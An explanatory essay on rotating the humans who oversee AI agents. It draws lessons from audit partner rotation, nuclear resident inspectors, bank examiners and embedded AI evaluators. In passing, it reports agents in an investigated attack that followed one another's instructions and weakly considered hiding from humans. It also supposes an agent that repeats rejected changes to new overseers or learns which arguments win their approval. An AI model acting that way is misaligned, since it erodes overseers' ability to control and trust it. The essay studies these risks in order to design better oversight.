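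Some facts were not in the agents' logs. The transcripts referred repeatedly to a strict scorer, and anyone who read only them would have concluded that it existed. The investigators had to find out how OpenAI had set up the test to learn that it didn't. One OpenAI researcher also mentioned that the company had trained the agents to cooperate in certain situations, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions so readily. The investigators had no mandate to pursue this explanation, but without the remark they might not have thought of it.

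People who can explain a system usually have opinions about it too. The investigators found that agents had only rarely and weakly considered how to hide from humans, and they note that this matched the impression of OpenAI's researchers. The two groups may have reached the right answer separately, or the investigators' conversations with those researchers may have influenced what they expected to find. The agreement would have been more informative if the investigators had written down their own conclusion before asking for anyone else's, as Daniel does in his cold review.

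Daniel will need similar help with the folder warning. The colleague who rebuilt the release process in August did the work herself, so Daniel could read the agent's entire log for that year without learning about the change. She could tell him about it in a minute, and he would not have to ask her what she thinks of the agent.

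## Mandatory rotation of financial auditors

Financial auditors also depend on insiders to explain what they find. An auditor can count the unsold stock in a company's warehouse, but she usually has to ask the managers why they expect to sell it. After ten years of accepting their explanations, she may have stopped testing them. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe make auditors rotate because they fear that long contact with a client weakens an auditor's judgement, whereas armies and hospitals rotate staff for other reasons.

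An audit firm puts one of its partners in charge of each client's audit. Partner rotation replaces that partner while the firm keeps the client, whereas firm rotation replaces the whole firm.

Partner rotation resembles Daniel's arrival on Ruth's team. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) point out in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* that it leaves in place the firm's methods, most of its team and its working papers, which record what the auditors tested and concluded. This continuity limits a newcomer's mistakes, but the new partner may come from the same team and share its assumptions. Firm rotation replaces the whole team, which brings a fresher look but loses more knowledge.

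Supporters of rotation also argue that an auditor who knows a successor will go through her work may take more care, to avoid embarrassment. Opponents reply that new auditors know too little about the client, that switching is expensive, and that an auditor who will lose a client on a fixed date has less reason to study it.

### Who has to leave, and when

The US Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 203 bars a firm from auditing a public company if the partner in charge, or the partner who reviews the audit, has worked on it in each of the previous five years. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, added a seven-year limit for certain other partners. PwC (2003) reprints an answer from SEC staff explaining how long each partner must then stay off the audit.

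The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), which applies mainly to listed companies, banks and insurers, requires both partners and firms to rotate.

| Who must leave | Longest stay | Break before returning |
|---|---|---|
| US: partner in charge and reviewing partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| US: other audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU: partners responsible for the audit | 7 years | 3 years |
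| EU: the audit firm | 10 years, unless extended | 4 years |

EU countries may set shorter limits. They may also let a company keep its audit firm for up to 20 years if it invites competing bids after the first ten, or up to 24 if it hires a second firm to audit alongside the first. In exceptional cases a regulator can add two more years. Under the 24-year option, an independent second opinion partly substitutes for replacing the first auditor. Daniel's company could similarly let Ruth stay longer if a reviewer who has not read her notes works beside her.

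Within each firm, the most senior staff have to rotate gradually, as individuals rather than as a team. Those who stay can teach newcomers about the client, though they can also pass on mistaken norms, as members of the laboratory groups did. A European company's auditors change a few at a time for years, then all leave together when the company has to change firms.

Separate limits for partners and firms can leave some partners with short terms. If one partner serves seven years and the firm has to leave after ten, the next partner gets only three. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2025) examines how such short terms affect audits in Italy, which has had both kinds of limit since 2006. If a company rotated its AI overseers every two years and replaced the whole team every three, every second overseer would serve only one year and could spend a third of it learning the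 job.

### Why the United States stopped at partners

Sarbanes-Oxley also ordered a study of firm rotation. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates public spending and policy for Congress, reported in November 2003 that rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, because the old firm's knowledge of the client would be lost. *Audit rotation misinformation*, a short article on the law, quotes the finding.

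The idea returned in 2011 under James Doty, chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors of US public companies. According to Treasury & Risk (2011), Doty cited cases in which auditors had allowed clients to backdate major contracts, and one in which a company had altered its rules to avoid retracting an earnings announcement. Richard Hatfield, a University of Alabama professor who had studied both kinds of rotation, told Treasury & Risk that moving from partner rotation to firm rotation would achieve little.

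Audit firms warned that rotation would lead to more errors and higher costs. The PCAOB dropped the proposal in early 2014 after opposition in Congress the year before, and Horton and colleagues attribute its decision to political pressure. European lawmakers also compromised on their first proposal, which would have limited firms to six years. Several of the most relevant studies appeared only after the PCAOB's decision, so that decision is weak evidence against firm rotation.

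### What the old auditor tells the new one

When a European audit firm leaves a client, it must give its successor a file of relevant information about that client. The successor also gets the detailed reports the old firm wrote for the client's audit committee, which oversees the audit on the board's behalf, and information the old firm sent to regulators. The old firm has to be able to prove that it handed all this over. The reports contain conclusions as well as facts, so the new firm starts its review already knowing what the old firm concluded.

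In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2610* sets the rules for communication between old and new auditors. Before accepting a client, the new auditor asks the client's managers to let the old auditor answer questions. Sawyer Assurance (2019), a practitioner's blog, describes the usual questions under a similar American standard, including whether anything cast doubt on the managers' integrity and whether they disagreed with the old auditor about accounting policies or audit procedures. If the old auditor can't answer fully, for example because of a lawsuit, he has to say that his reply is limited and why. The ASB (2021), which writes the standard that the blog describes, proposed requiring new auditors to ask also about actual or suspected fraud and breaches of the law.

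Most of these questions are about problems. A successor looks harder after hearing his predecessor's doubts, but reassurance gives him a reason to look less closely. Ruth could follow the same principle by telling Daniel at once which parts of the agent's work she never understood. Her doubts could still cause false alarms in his cold review, so she should withhold any about the particular changes he is about to judge in it.

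These rules have a weakness in that they require the client's permission. Managers with something to hide can refuse, although a refusal would alarm most successors. The billing agent should have no say in what Ruth tells Daniel.

A new auditor cannot adopt the old one's conclusions without checking them. This year's accounts start from last year's closing figures, so if the old auditor valued €3 million of stock at €5 million, the error carries over. Under *AS 2610*, the successor may read the old working papers to decide how much to test the opening figures. But she alone is responsible for her conclusions, and her report may not cite her predecessor's work as a basis for them. Daniel's company could adopt the same rule. He could read why Ruth ignored folder warnings, but he could not approve the next one just because she had always approved them.

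Under the PCAOB's *AS 2610 ARM Amendment*, a successor who finds a likely error in accounts the predecessor audited should ask the client to arrange a discussion among all three. Ruth should also hear about the folder, because she may be approving similar changes in her new team.

Working papers can also mislead if nobody explains what they are for. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly* describes how Gridsum, a Beijing software company, hired the audit firm Marcum Asia in June 2018 to audit three years of accounts, then dismissed it before it had finished. Marcum Asia had already sent its draft papers to the next auditor, but the two firms had not agreed on how the successor could use them. If Ruth leaves half-finished investigations in a shared folder, she should mark them as unfinished, or Daniel may read her guesses as findings.

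### After a new partner arrives

*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusually direct data from China on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require to a company's draft accounts. ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports that auditors made adjustments in 66 per cent of years unaffected by mandatory partner rotation. The share was 77 per cent in a partner's last year before rotation and 75 per cent in the successor's first year. Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profits as raised them, and the downward adjustments cut reported profits by an average of 16.2 per cent.

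The extra corrections therefore began before the newcomer arrived, probably because departing partners expected someone to check their work. If overseers behave the same way, the company should tell Ruth in her first month that a successor will recheck her approvals.

More corrections do not always mean a better audit, since a newcomer may insist on changes that an experienced partner would rightly have considered unnecessary. China may also be a favourable place to test rotation. Tianyu Zhang, one of the researchers, said that long relationships between Chinese auditors and clients could encourage collusion. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 listed Chinese companies and found that audits improved in the three years after partner rotation. The improvement was clearest in provinces with less developed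 legal institutions and no dominant group of audit firms, and the study found none where legal institutions were more developed or a few large firms dominated. Chinese audits also have two responsible partners and only one rotates, so the other keeps some knowledge of the client.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found much less benefit in the United States, using PCAOB data from 2008 to 2014. CPA Practice Advisor puts the sample at 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms, with 2,385 mandatory partner rotations. Audits did not get worse the longer a partner stayed, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Audit hours rose and fees fell after a rotation, but both changes later reversed. Departing partners also spent fewer hours on the audit in their last two years, the opposite of what would be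 expected if they feared embarrassment.

One possible reason is that American firms prepare for the change. Gipper and colleagues found evidence of "shadowing", in which the next lead partner presumably works alongside the current one. This would shorten the learning period, but it could also pass on the old partner's views before the newcomer had formed her own. Daniel should therefore do his cold review before he watches Ruth work.

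Rotation may lose some of its benefit if auditors can later return to the same client. In China, audit partners could return after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that they were more likely to do so when the client had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended, and that returning partners tended to treat former clients more favourably. An overseer who had come to trust an AI agent too much might likewise do so again on her return, particularly if her manager invited her back because her replacement had been stricter.

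### After a new firm arrives

Much of the evidence on firm rotation comes from Italy, which has required it since 1975. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that outgoing firms did not reduce their effort but charged 7 per cent more than normal in their final year. Incoming firms worked 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16 per cent less, so they earned about 28 per cent less per hour. Their later fee increases more than recovered the discount. The quality of the audited profits was lower in the first three years after a rotation than in later years. In Zanella's summary, *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, the researchers warn that the harm might be greater in a larger market such as the United States.

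Horton and colleagues also cite an older American study that found a higher rate of audit failures at the start of an engagement, and another that found lower audit quality in the first two or three years.

Incentives, as well as learning, could explain later improvement. Before 2006, Italian companies appointed audit firms for three years and could renew the appointment twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, expected audits to be better in the third term, when the firm could not be reappointed and had less reason to please the client. Using data on listed non-financial companies from 1985 to 2004, they found that auditors were more cautious in that term. But the auditors also knew the client best by then, so the data cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of no longer seeking renewal.

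Horton and colleagues tried to separate the effects of partner and firm rotation. They studied 1,100 sets of annual accounts from 227 listed Italian companies between 2006 and 2012. The sample included 74 compulsory changes of partner within the same firm and 76 changes of both firm and partner.

One of their measures is the unexpected change in working capital, which is mostly stock and customers' unpaid invoices, minus the company's own unpaid bills. Suppose a company has working capital of €20 million, and its sales rise from €100 million to €110 million. If working capital grew in step with sales, it would reach €22 million. If it reaches €27 million, the extra €5 million counts as abnormal. The managers may have recorded sales too early, or the company may simply have delivered a large order in December.

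Across this measure and two related ones, the abnormal amounts were 26 to 36 per cent smaller in years with a new partner. That reduction would cut the €5 million in the example to between €3.2 million and €3.7 million. Changing the firm as well produced no further improvement. Share returns tracked reported profits less closely after a change of firm, which suggests investors trusted those profits less.

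The drawbacks of replacing the firm may have cancelled out the benefits. Alternatively, partners may audit better under both rules because they know that a rival firm will eventually examine their work. In that case, firm rotation would be useful even though quality does not rise when the new firm arrives. Horton and colleagues could not test this second explanation, because no Italian companies rotated only partners under the same conditions. The weak American results fit it, since US companies do not have to change audit firms. But the Italian companies' reporting did not improve in an auditor's last year, when fear of a rival's criticism should be strongest.

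The sample also ends before the EU rule took effect in June 2016, and Italy's limits were nine years for firms and six for partners. Because the results come from a similar rule, they are only indirect evidence about the EU one.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the older research followed companies that chose to change auditors. A company may do that when it is in financial trouble or has fallen out with its auditor, in which case the new auditor starts with a riskier client. The hospital records from Ontario had a similar problem, because difficult operations were more likely to involve a handover. The working paper *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) found that changes of firm and early changes of partner were more disruptive than mandatory partner rotations, and more likely to affect quality. Evidence from unplanned departures may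 therefore exaggerate the harm of scheduled rotation.

Researchers also disagree about which data indicate a good audit. If a new auditor makes a company write off €2 million of stock that her predecessor should have questioned, the Chinese data count this as an adjustment, in her favour. It could count against her in the measures that Horton and colleagues used, which treat an abnormal amount as a warning sign whether it raises or lowers profit. *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality* reports that Italian audits improved after firm rotation, largely because more of the abnormal amounts lowered profits. Daniel's company would face the same difficulty if it judged him by how many changes he rejected.

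Unlike earlier studies, the same paper adjusted its results for audit fees. If a new firm accepts a low fee and does less work, a study that ignores fees may wrongly attribute any drop in audit quality to the firm's unfamiliarity with the client. The low-fee explanation is hard to reconcile with the 17 per cent rise in first-year hours, unless the new firms used less experienced staff.

### Where the comparison with AI oversight breaks down

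Both the American and the European rules preserve the record of earlier audits and have someone else judge it. Daniel's company could do the same by keeping the raw logs and the register of Ruth's decisions, and making Daniel responsible for his own conclusions. The evidence for replacing the whole team on a fixed date is weaker, since a new partner sometimes improved audits but the benefits of a new firm were harder to find.

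A client influences its auditor largely through fees. Managers usually have a say in whether the auditor keeps the job, and an auditor who resists them can lose years of income. Rotation weakens this pressure because the income will end on a set date, however cooperative the auditor has been. EU law also restricts fees directly. For example, if an audit firm becomes too dependent on one client, that client's audit committee has to consider whether the firm should continue as auditor.

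The billing agent neither pays Ruth nor decides whether she keeps her job, so replacing her would not bring the part of the benefit that comes from ending a financial relationship. None of these studies separated that part from the effect of ending a familiar relationship. Audit results may therefore overstate what rotation would achieve for AI overseers. They could also understate it, because Ruth deals with the agent every working day, while an auditor may see a client's managers for only part of the year. The comparison is closer when an AI developer pays outside auditors, because they can lose the developer as a client.

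Ruth's manager does control her pay, and he likes a year without delays. Replacing her with Daniel would leave that pressure in place, and the manager could also remove Daniel early if he proved too strict. EU regulators must receive an explanation when a client dismisses its auditor during an engagement. The company could similarly require the manager to explain any early removal to someone outside the team, particularly if Daniel had just blocked a release.

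## Resident inspectors and evaluators embedded in AI companies

A resident nuclear inspector works at one power plant all year and lives nearby, whereas financial auditors usually spend only part of the year with a client. The inspector has more chances to notice problems, but over time she may also come to see them as the plant's managers do. In September 2026, AI companies began inviting evaluators to work in their offices under similar arrangements. The companies have said little about how long evaluators should stay. American nuclear regulators have changed their own policy on this five times.

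### Inspectors who live near the plant

Until the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspected commercial nuclear power plants by sending inspectors from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, and much of that reading records, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 1978 the NRC began stationing inspectors at the plants full time. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, a recent comparison with other agencies, counts 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations.

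Congress soon worried that daily contact would make the inspectors lose their objectivity. According to Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, the NRC responded by choosing experienced people, keeping them in frequent touch with regional supervisors and letting them stay at one site for no more than three years. The NRC also discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, according to its *Resident Inspector Program* (2022).

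The limit has changed repeatedly since then.

| Year | Longest stay at one site | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Fear of lost objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Fear that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at the plant |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling posts |

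Each time the NRC relaxed the limit, it was short of staff or money. In 1981 it also concluded that objectivity had not been a problem, but it had limited ways to tell. Canada had stationed two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and its regulator told GAO that it knew of no case of lost objectivity. Visiting inspectors could also compromise their independence. The NRC suspended one for 30 days because he had accepted free tickets from a utility employee.

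GAO thought the NRC could protect objectivity without forcing inspectors to move. Some regional offices gave inspectors a new supervisor every three years, visited plants monthly, or sent inspectors to another plant for two weeks. One inspector said he could not judge whether a plant was clean enough until he had seen others. Ruth could similarly spend a week with a team that oversees a different agent, and might learn that others investigate the warnings she ignores.

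The NRC also told supervisors how to recognize a loss of objectivity. The signs include an inspector relying on what the plant tells her without checking it, becoming protective of the plant, or becoming hostile towards it. Ruth's supervisor could have found the first sign in any month by asking how often she had tested the agent's explanations, without having to show that the agent had influenced her.

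### Why the limit kept getting longer

The inspectors GAO interviewed generally needed one to two years to become comfortable at a plant, partly because American plants do not share a standard design. Some said it took them a couple of years to see a pattern in faults they had noticed separately in their early months. If learning takes two years, a three-year limit leaves one year of fully competent inspection and a ten-year limit leaves eight.

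Relocation also led inspectors to leave. When the NRC began assigning regional inspectors to plants, the annual loss of reactor inspectors rose from 3.5 per cent to 17 per cent, and most of those who left had expected or received a reassignment. In 1983 the NRC estimated that an inspector would lose about $7,700 on an average move. According to an NRC account of the incentives, it has since offered relocation payments, typically 10 to 25 per cent of base salary.

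Callan's figures show that a formal limit may be a poor guide to actual turnover. In November 1997, when the limit was five years, junior resident inspectors had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years and senior ones for 2.1. If everyone had stayed the full five years, with arrivals spread evenly, the average would have been 2.5, so many junior inspectors were leaving their sites long before the rule required it. That year, 22 per cent of all resident inspectors left the programme. At that rate, only 17 per cent of a new group would still be in it after seven years, so a seven-year limit would affect a small minority.

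An AI company should therefore find out how long its overseers already stay before it sets a limit. If most leave within 18 months, a two-year limit will mainly remove the few people with long experience. Unplanned departures also give successors less chance to prepare. In 1997 the NRC was sending many new inspectors to plants within six months of hiring them, before they had finished qualifying, because almost nobody inside the agency applied for the posts. They brought a fresh view of the plants but may not have understood much of what they saw.

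The NRC's commissioners most recently raised the limit, to ten years, because the agency was still struggling to fill posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). One commissioner, Hanson, argued that having to move at least every seven years made the job hard to fill (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The commissioners ordered a later assessment of whether the change helps recruitment and retention, but not of its effect on objectivity.

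NRC staff had given assurances that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity during longer stays, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). The inspector general had criticised the agency for keeping two inconsistent sets of guidance, one with a strict seven-year limit and one that allowed exceptions. The NRC then dropped the strict version.

The comparison with other agencies was also reassuring. Most of the Energy Department's representatives at nuclear facilities stay at one site for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose programme is the most similar to the NRC's, abolished its limit on time at one site in 2022. Officials at neither agency were worried about objectivity. But the comparison covers only officials' concerns, and officials at an agency that never measures objectivity would have little evidence of a problem.

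Resident inspectors will soon have fewer visiting inspectors to compare notes with. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that reduce annual hours of direct inspection by 38 per cent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC expects their work to reduce the size and frequency of inspections by regional teams. A plant's safety will then depend more on its resident inspectors, who may each stay for ten years, and fewer outsiders will be there to notice if they come to share a blind spot.

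### Overlap, partners and returning inspectors

The NRC's reactor inspection manual (2026) allows a new resident inspector to arrive up to 12 months before the old one leaves. Plants with one or two reactors have two inspectors, and those with three have three. If their departure dates differ, the inspectors at a plant form a small staggered cohort. An inspector who becomes the senior one at the same plant is not allowed another ten years there.

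Factories that make nuclear fuel have shorter overlaps, usually about three months. Two people are paid for one post during the overlap. Under the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), the factory pays only for the newcomer's direct inspection work, and the NRC covers the rest of the overlap's cost. Each inspector must also spend at least one week a year inspecting somewhere else.

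A long overlap protects against the kind of ignorance that led American units in Afghanistan to order the same trucks twice, but it also gives the old inspector up to a year to teach the newcomer which problems to ignore. Neither manual's turnover rules provide for a cold review. The NRC could easily add one, since the newcomer is already there and someone else is still responsible for the plant.

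Inspectors should not normally return to a plant where they were resident. A regional administrator may allow it after at least four years elsewhere, and is supposed to consider whether the plant's senior managers have changed since. This test is sensible because an inspector who returns to the same managers may resume the same relationships. For a human returning to oversee an AI agent, the equivalent questions are whether the company has replaced the agent and whether the new one has the old one's memory.

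The NRC also tells inspectors to spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays, and to avoid a predictable pattern. Rotation does less good if plant staff can predict when and how each new inspector will check.

### Bank examiners and a bribery experiment

Bank examiners may work inside the same large bank for years, and they too can suffer from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it supervises. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and a workplace where people were afraid to speak up. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

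If capture happens within three weeks, no practical limit on an examiner's stay could prevent it. That is too little time for a bank to win over a sceptical newcomer through friendship alone. The newcomer was more likely adopting the norms of other examiners, as newcomers did in the laboratory groups. Rotating examiners one at a time would leave those norms in place. GAO reviewed two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and concluded in 2019 and 2020 that each could do more to address the risk of capture.

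Rotation has a clearer effect on deliberate corruption. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) tested a German government policy of moving officials out of posts vulnerable to bribery. In the experiment, one participant played a briber and could offer money to another, who played an official. The official could take the money and then choose between two options, one of which helped the briber but was worse overall. Some pairs stayed together, while others changed partners at random every round. With changing partners, the average bribe fell by almost half, and harmful decisions caused by bribery fell by about two-thirds.

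A bribe is risky for the person paying it because the official can keep the money and do nothing in return. If the two expect to meet again, they can reward each other for cooperating. Rotation reduces bribery in this game because it ends a relationship that both sides want to continue.

Ruth and the agent have no such bargain. The officials in the experiment also did not need to know their partners to do the job, so changing partners did not make them worse at it. Abbink's result is therefore more relevant to evaluators who hope for future contracts from an AI company than to overseers who have come to believe what an agent tells them.

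### What AI companies have promised

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea (CNBC, 2026). At the end of that month, executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

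Anthropic announced the first embedded team in mid-September. The evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They will have access similar to that of employees to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. OpenAI said in an online post around the start of October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks.

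Neither company appears to have published a limit on how long an evaluator may stay, a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job there, or rules for handing over to a successor. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It is also unclear whether "employee-like access" includes the raw logs of the company's most capable agents, since employees often have different permissions.

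State laws could eventually supply some of these rules. In September, California's governor signed two laws on independent verification organisations, which would check AI companies' work. One creates a framework for them and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. NPR reported that no law yet required outside evaluations, though Illinois's SB 315, an audit law for AI developers, appears to be an exception. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, also relies on these organisations. A public registry could record how long each auditor had worked with each developer, which would make a term limit easy to enforce.

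*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends replacing assessors who work with a single AI company after a set period, similar to rotation rules in financial auditing. It also warns that assessors may go easy on a company that could later hire them. It does not specify how long the period should be or what a departing assessor should tell the next one.

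### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a pool. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an evaluator's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, fears that evaluators who depend on AI companies for income will start approving whatever they see.

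Accenture has a second interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models and help other businesses adopt them. The two companies did not address this conflict in their press releases about the evaluation work. Even if Anthropic replaced every member of the Faculty team each year, Accenture would have the same interest in keeping Anthropic as a partner. Financial auditing has the same limitation when individual auditors rotate but the firm stays.

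Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that the largest companies would pay $10 million to $50 million a year. Nuclear inspection shows that such an arrangement can work. Plants pay fees for inspection hours, but the NRC hires the inspectors and assigns them to plants. An AI company could likewise pay for its evaluators as long as it could not choose or remove them.

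Charities are another source of money. METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It takes no payment from AI companies, and Anthropic is discussing a trial with METR and other nonprofit evaluators in which the evaluators would use their own funds. But METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with them. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met before.

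The shortage of experts also limits rotation. Suppose five AI companies each have four embedded evaluators, who serve for two years and then cannot return to that company for four. If each company drew on its own group of evaluators, each would need 12, for a total of 60. By comparison, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If evaluators instead moved from one company to the next, 20 would be enough, because someone barred from one company could work at another. Nuclear inspectors already move between plants this way, but AI companies would have to admit people who had just spent two years learning a rival's secrets.

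### Too little time and too few conversations

Most outside evaluators have had too little time, the opposite problem from an inspector who stays too long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release, but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

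An evaluator who has four days with a model will probably miss more through lack of time than through familiarity with the company. Embedding could solve this problem, because the evaluator would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived. A strict one-year limit would lose much of that advantage. A better first guess would be two or three years, with departures staggered so that a colleague stays when each evaluator leaves, but nobody has tested any of these terms. The company should set the limit before the first evaluators arrive, because it may later be reluctant to lose the ones it gets on with.

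Evaluators also need company staff to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working closely with independent safety organisations.

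The public evidence does not settle who is right, and a company has good reasons to control who sees its secrets. But employees' fear of being dismissed for talking would hurt a new evaluator more than an experienced one. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned facts from OpenAI's staff that were not in the agents' logs. An evaluator who has been at a company for two years may know which engineer to ask, and that engineer may trust her. Her successor starts with a list of names at best, and if those people have become afraid to talk, he will depend on what the company officially tells him.

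A company could reduce this dependence by telling its staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with embedded evaluators without permission. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The protection would have to cover employees as well.

### The supervised party stays

Rotation replaces the inspectors but not the staff they inspect. A plant's engineers may work there for 20 years and deal with several inspectors in turn. They know the plant better than any new inspector, who starts by asking them how things work, and they can learn what each inspector tends to check. AI companies will have the same advantage over their embedded evaluators, because they decide which systems the evaluators see first and who shows them around.

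The supervised party also gets a new chance with each new overseer. Suppose the billing agent proposes a faulty change that each overseer has a 10 per cent chance of approving. If five overseers judge it independently in turn, the chance that at least one approves it is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). The agent may repeat the proposal without intending to exploit the rotation, simply because it still evaluates the change as good. A register of refusals would help if it automatically alerted Daniel when a new proposal resembled one that Ruth had turned down.

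Rotation puts overseers at a greater disadvantage when the AI agent they oversee has a long memory. After five overseers have each served two years, the newest knows the agent only from his own term, while the agent can search ten years of conversations with all five. Those conversations may show which arguments ended an objection and which led an overseer to check the server. The agent could learn to use the arguments that get changes approved, even if nobody designed it to persuade.

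Unlike a regulator dealing with a plant manager, the company can decide what the agent remembers. If it erased everything, Daniel would lose his best archive and might repeat a repair that had already failed, and the agent might propose changes that Ruth had refused. The company can avoid most of these problems by setting different rules for different kinds of memory.

| What the agent might remember | Why it is useful | Main danger | A possible rule |
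|---|---|---|---|
| Why it changed the code | Saves days of searching | Repeats its own mistaken reasons | Keep it in a file that people can read and correct |
| Past failures and repairs | Prevents repeated mistakes | May leave out failures that nobody noticed | Keep it |
| What Ruth approved or refused | Prevents repeated proposals | The agent cites her approval as proof | Keep it in the company's register, and hide her approvals from the agent during Daniel's cold review |
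| Which arguments convinced Ruth | Helps it explain things clearly | Helps it choose arguments that win approval | Delete it |

The last row also has a drawback. Suppose the agent has learned that Ruth prefers a short example to a long technical explanation. Knowing this helps the agent explain a change to her, but it could also help the agent persuade her. Daniel can tell the agent how he likes things explained, so the company loses little by deleting what the agent learned about Ruth.

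Even after deletion, the agent may still find Ruth's old comments in the code's history and work out what satisfied her, and training on her approvals could teach the model the same lesson. The informal proposal to confine contact with a new model to a few designated people goes further. It would also have a weaker model reword people's messages so that the system learns less about who is writing. Rewording might blur a precise technical question from Daniel, so it seems better suited to early tests of a new model than to daily work on billing code.

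The company may also replace the agent's underlying model more often than it replaces the overseers. If it copies the old memory into the new model, the new model will start with what the old one learned about Ruth and Daniel, so each upgrade is a good time to review that memory. The upgrade should not fall in the same month as a change of overseer, because Daniel would then be learning the job alongside an agent that nobody on the team had worked with.
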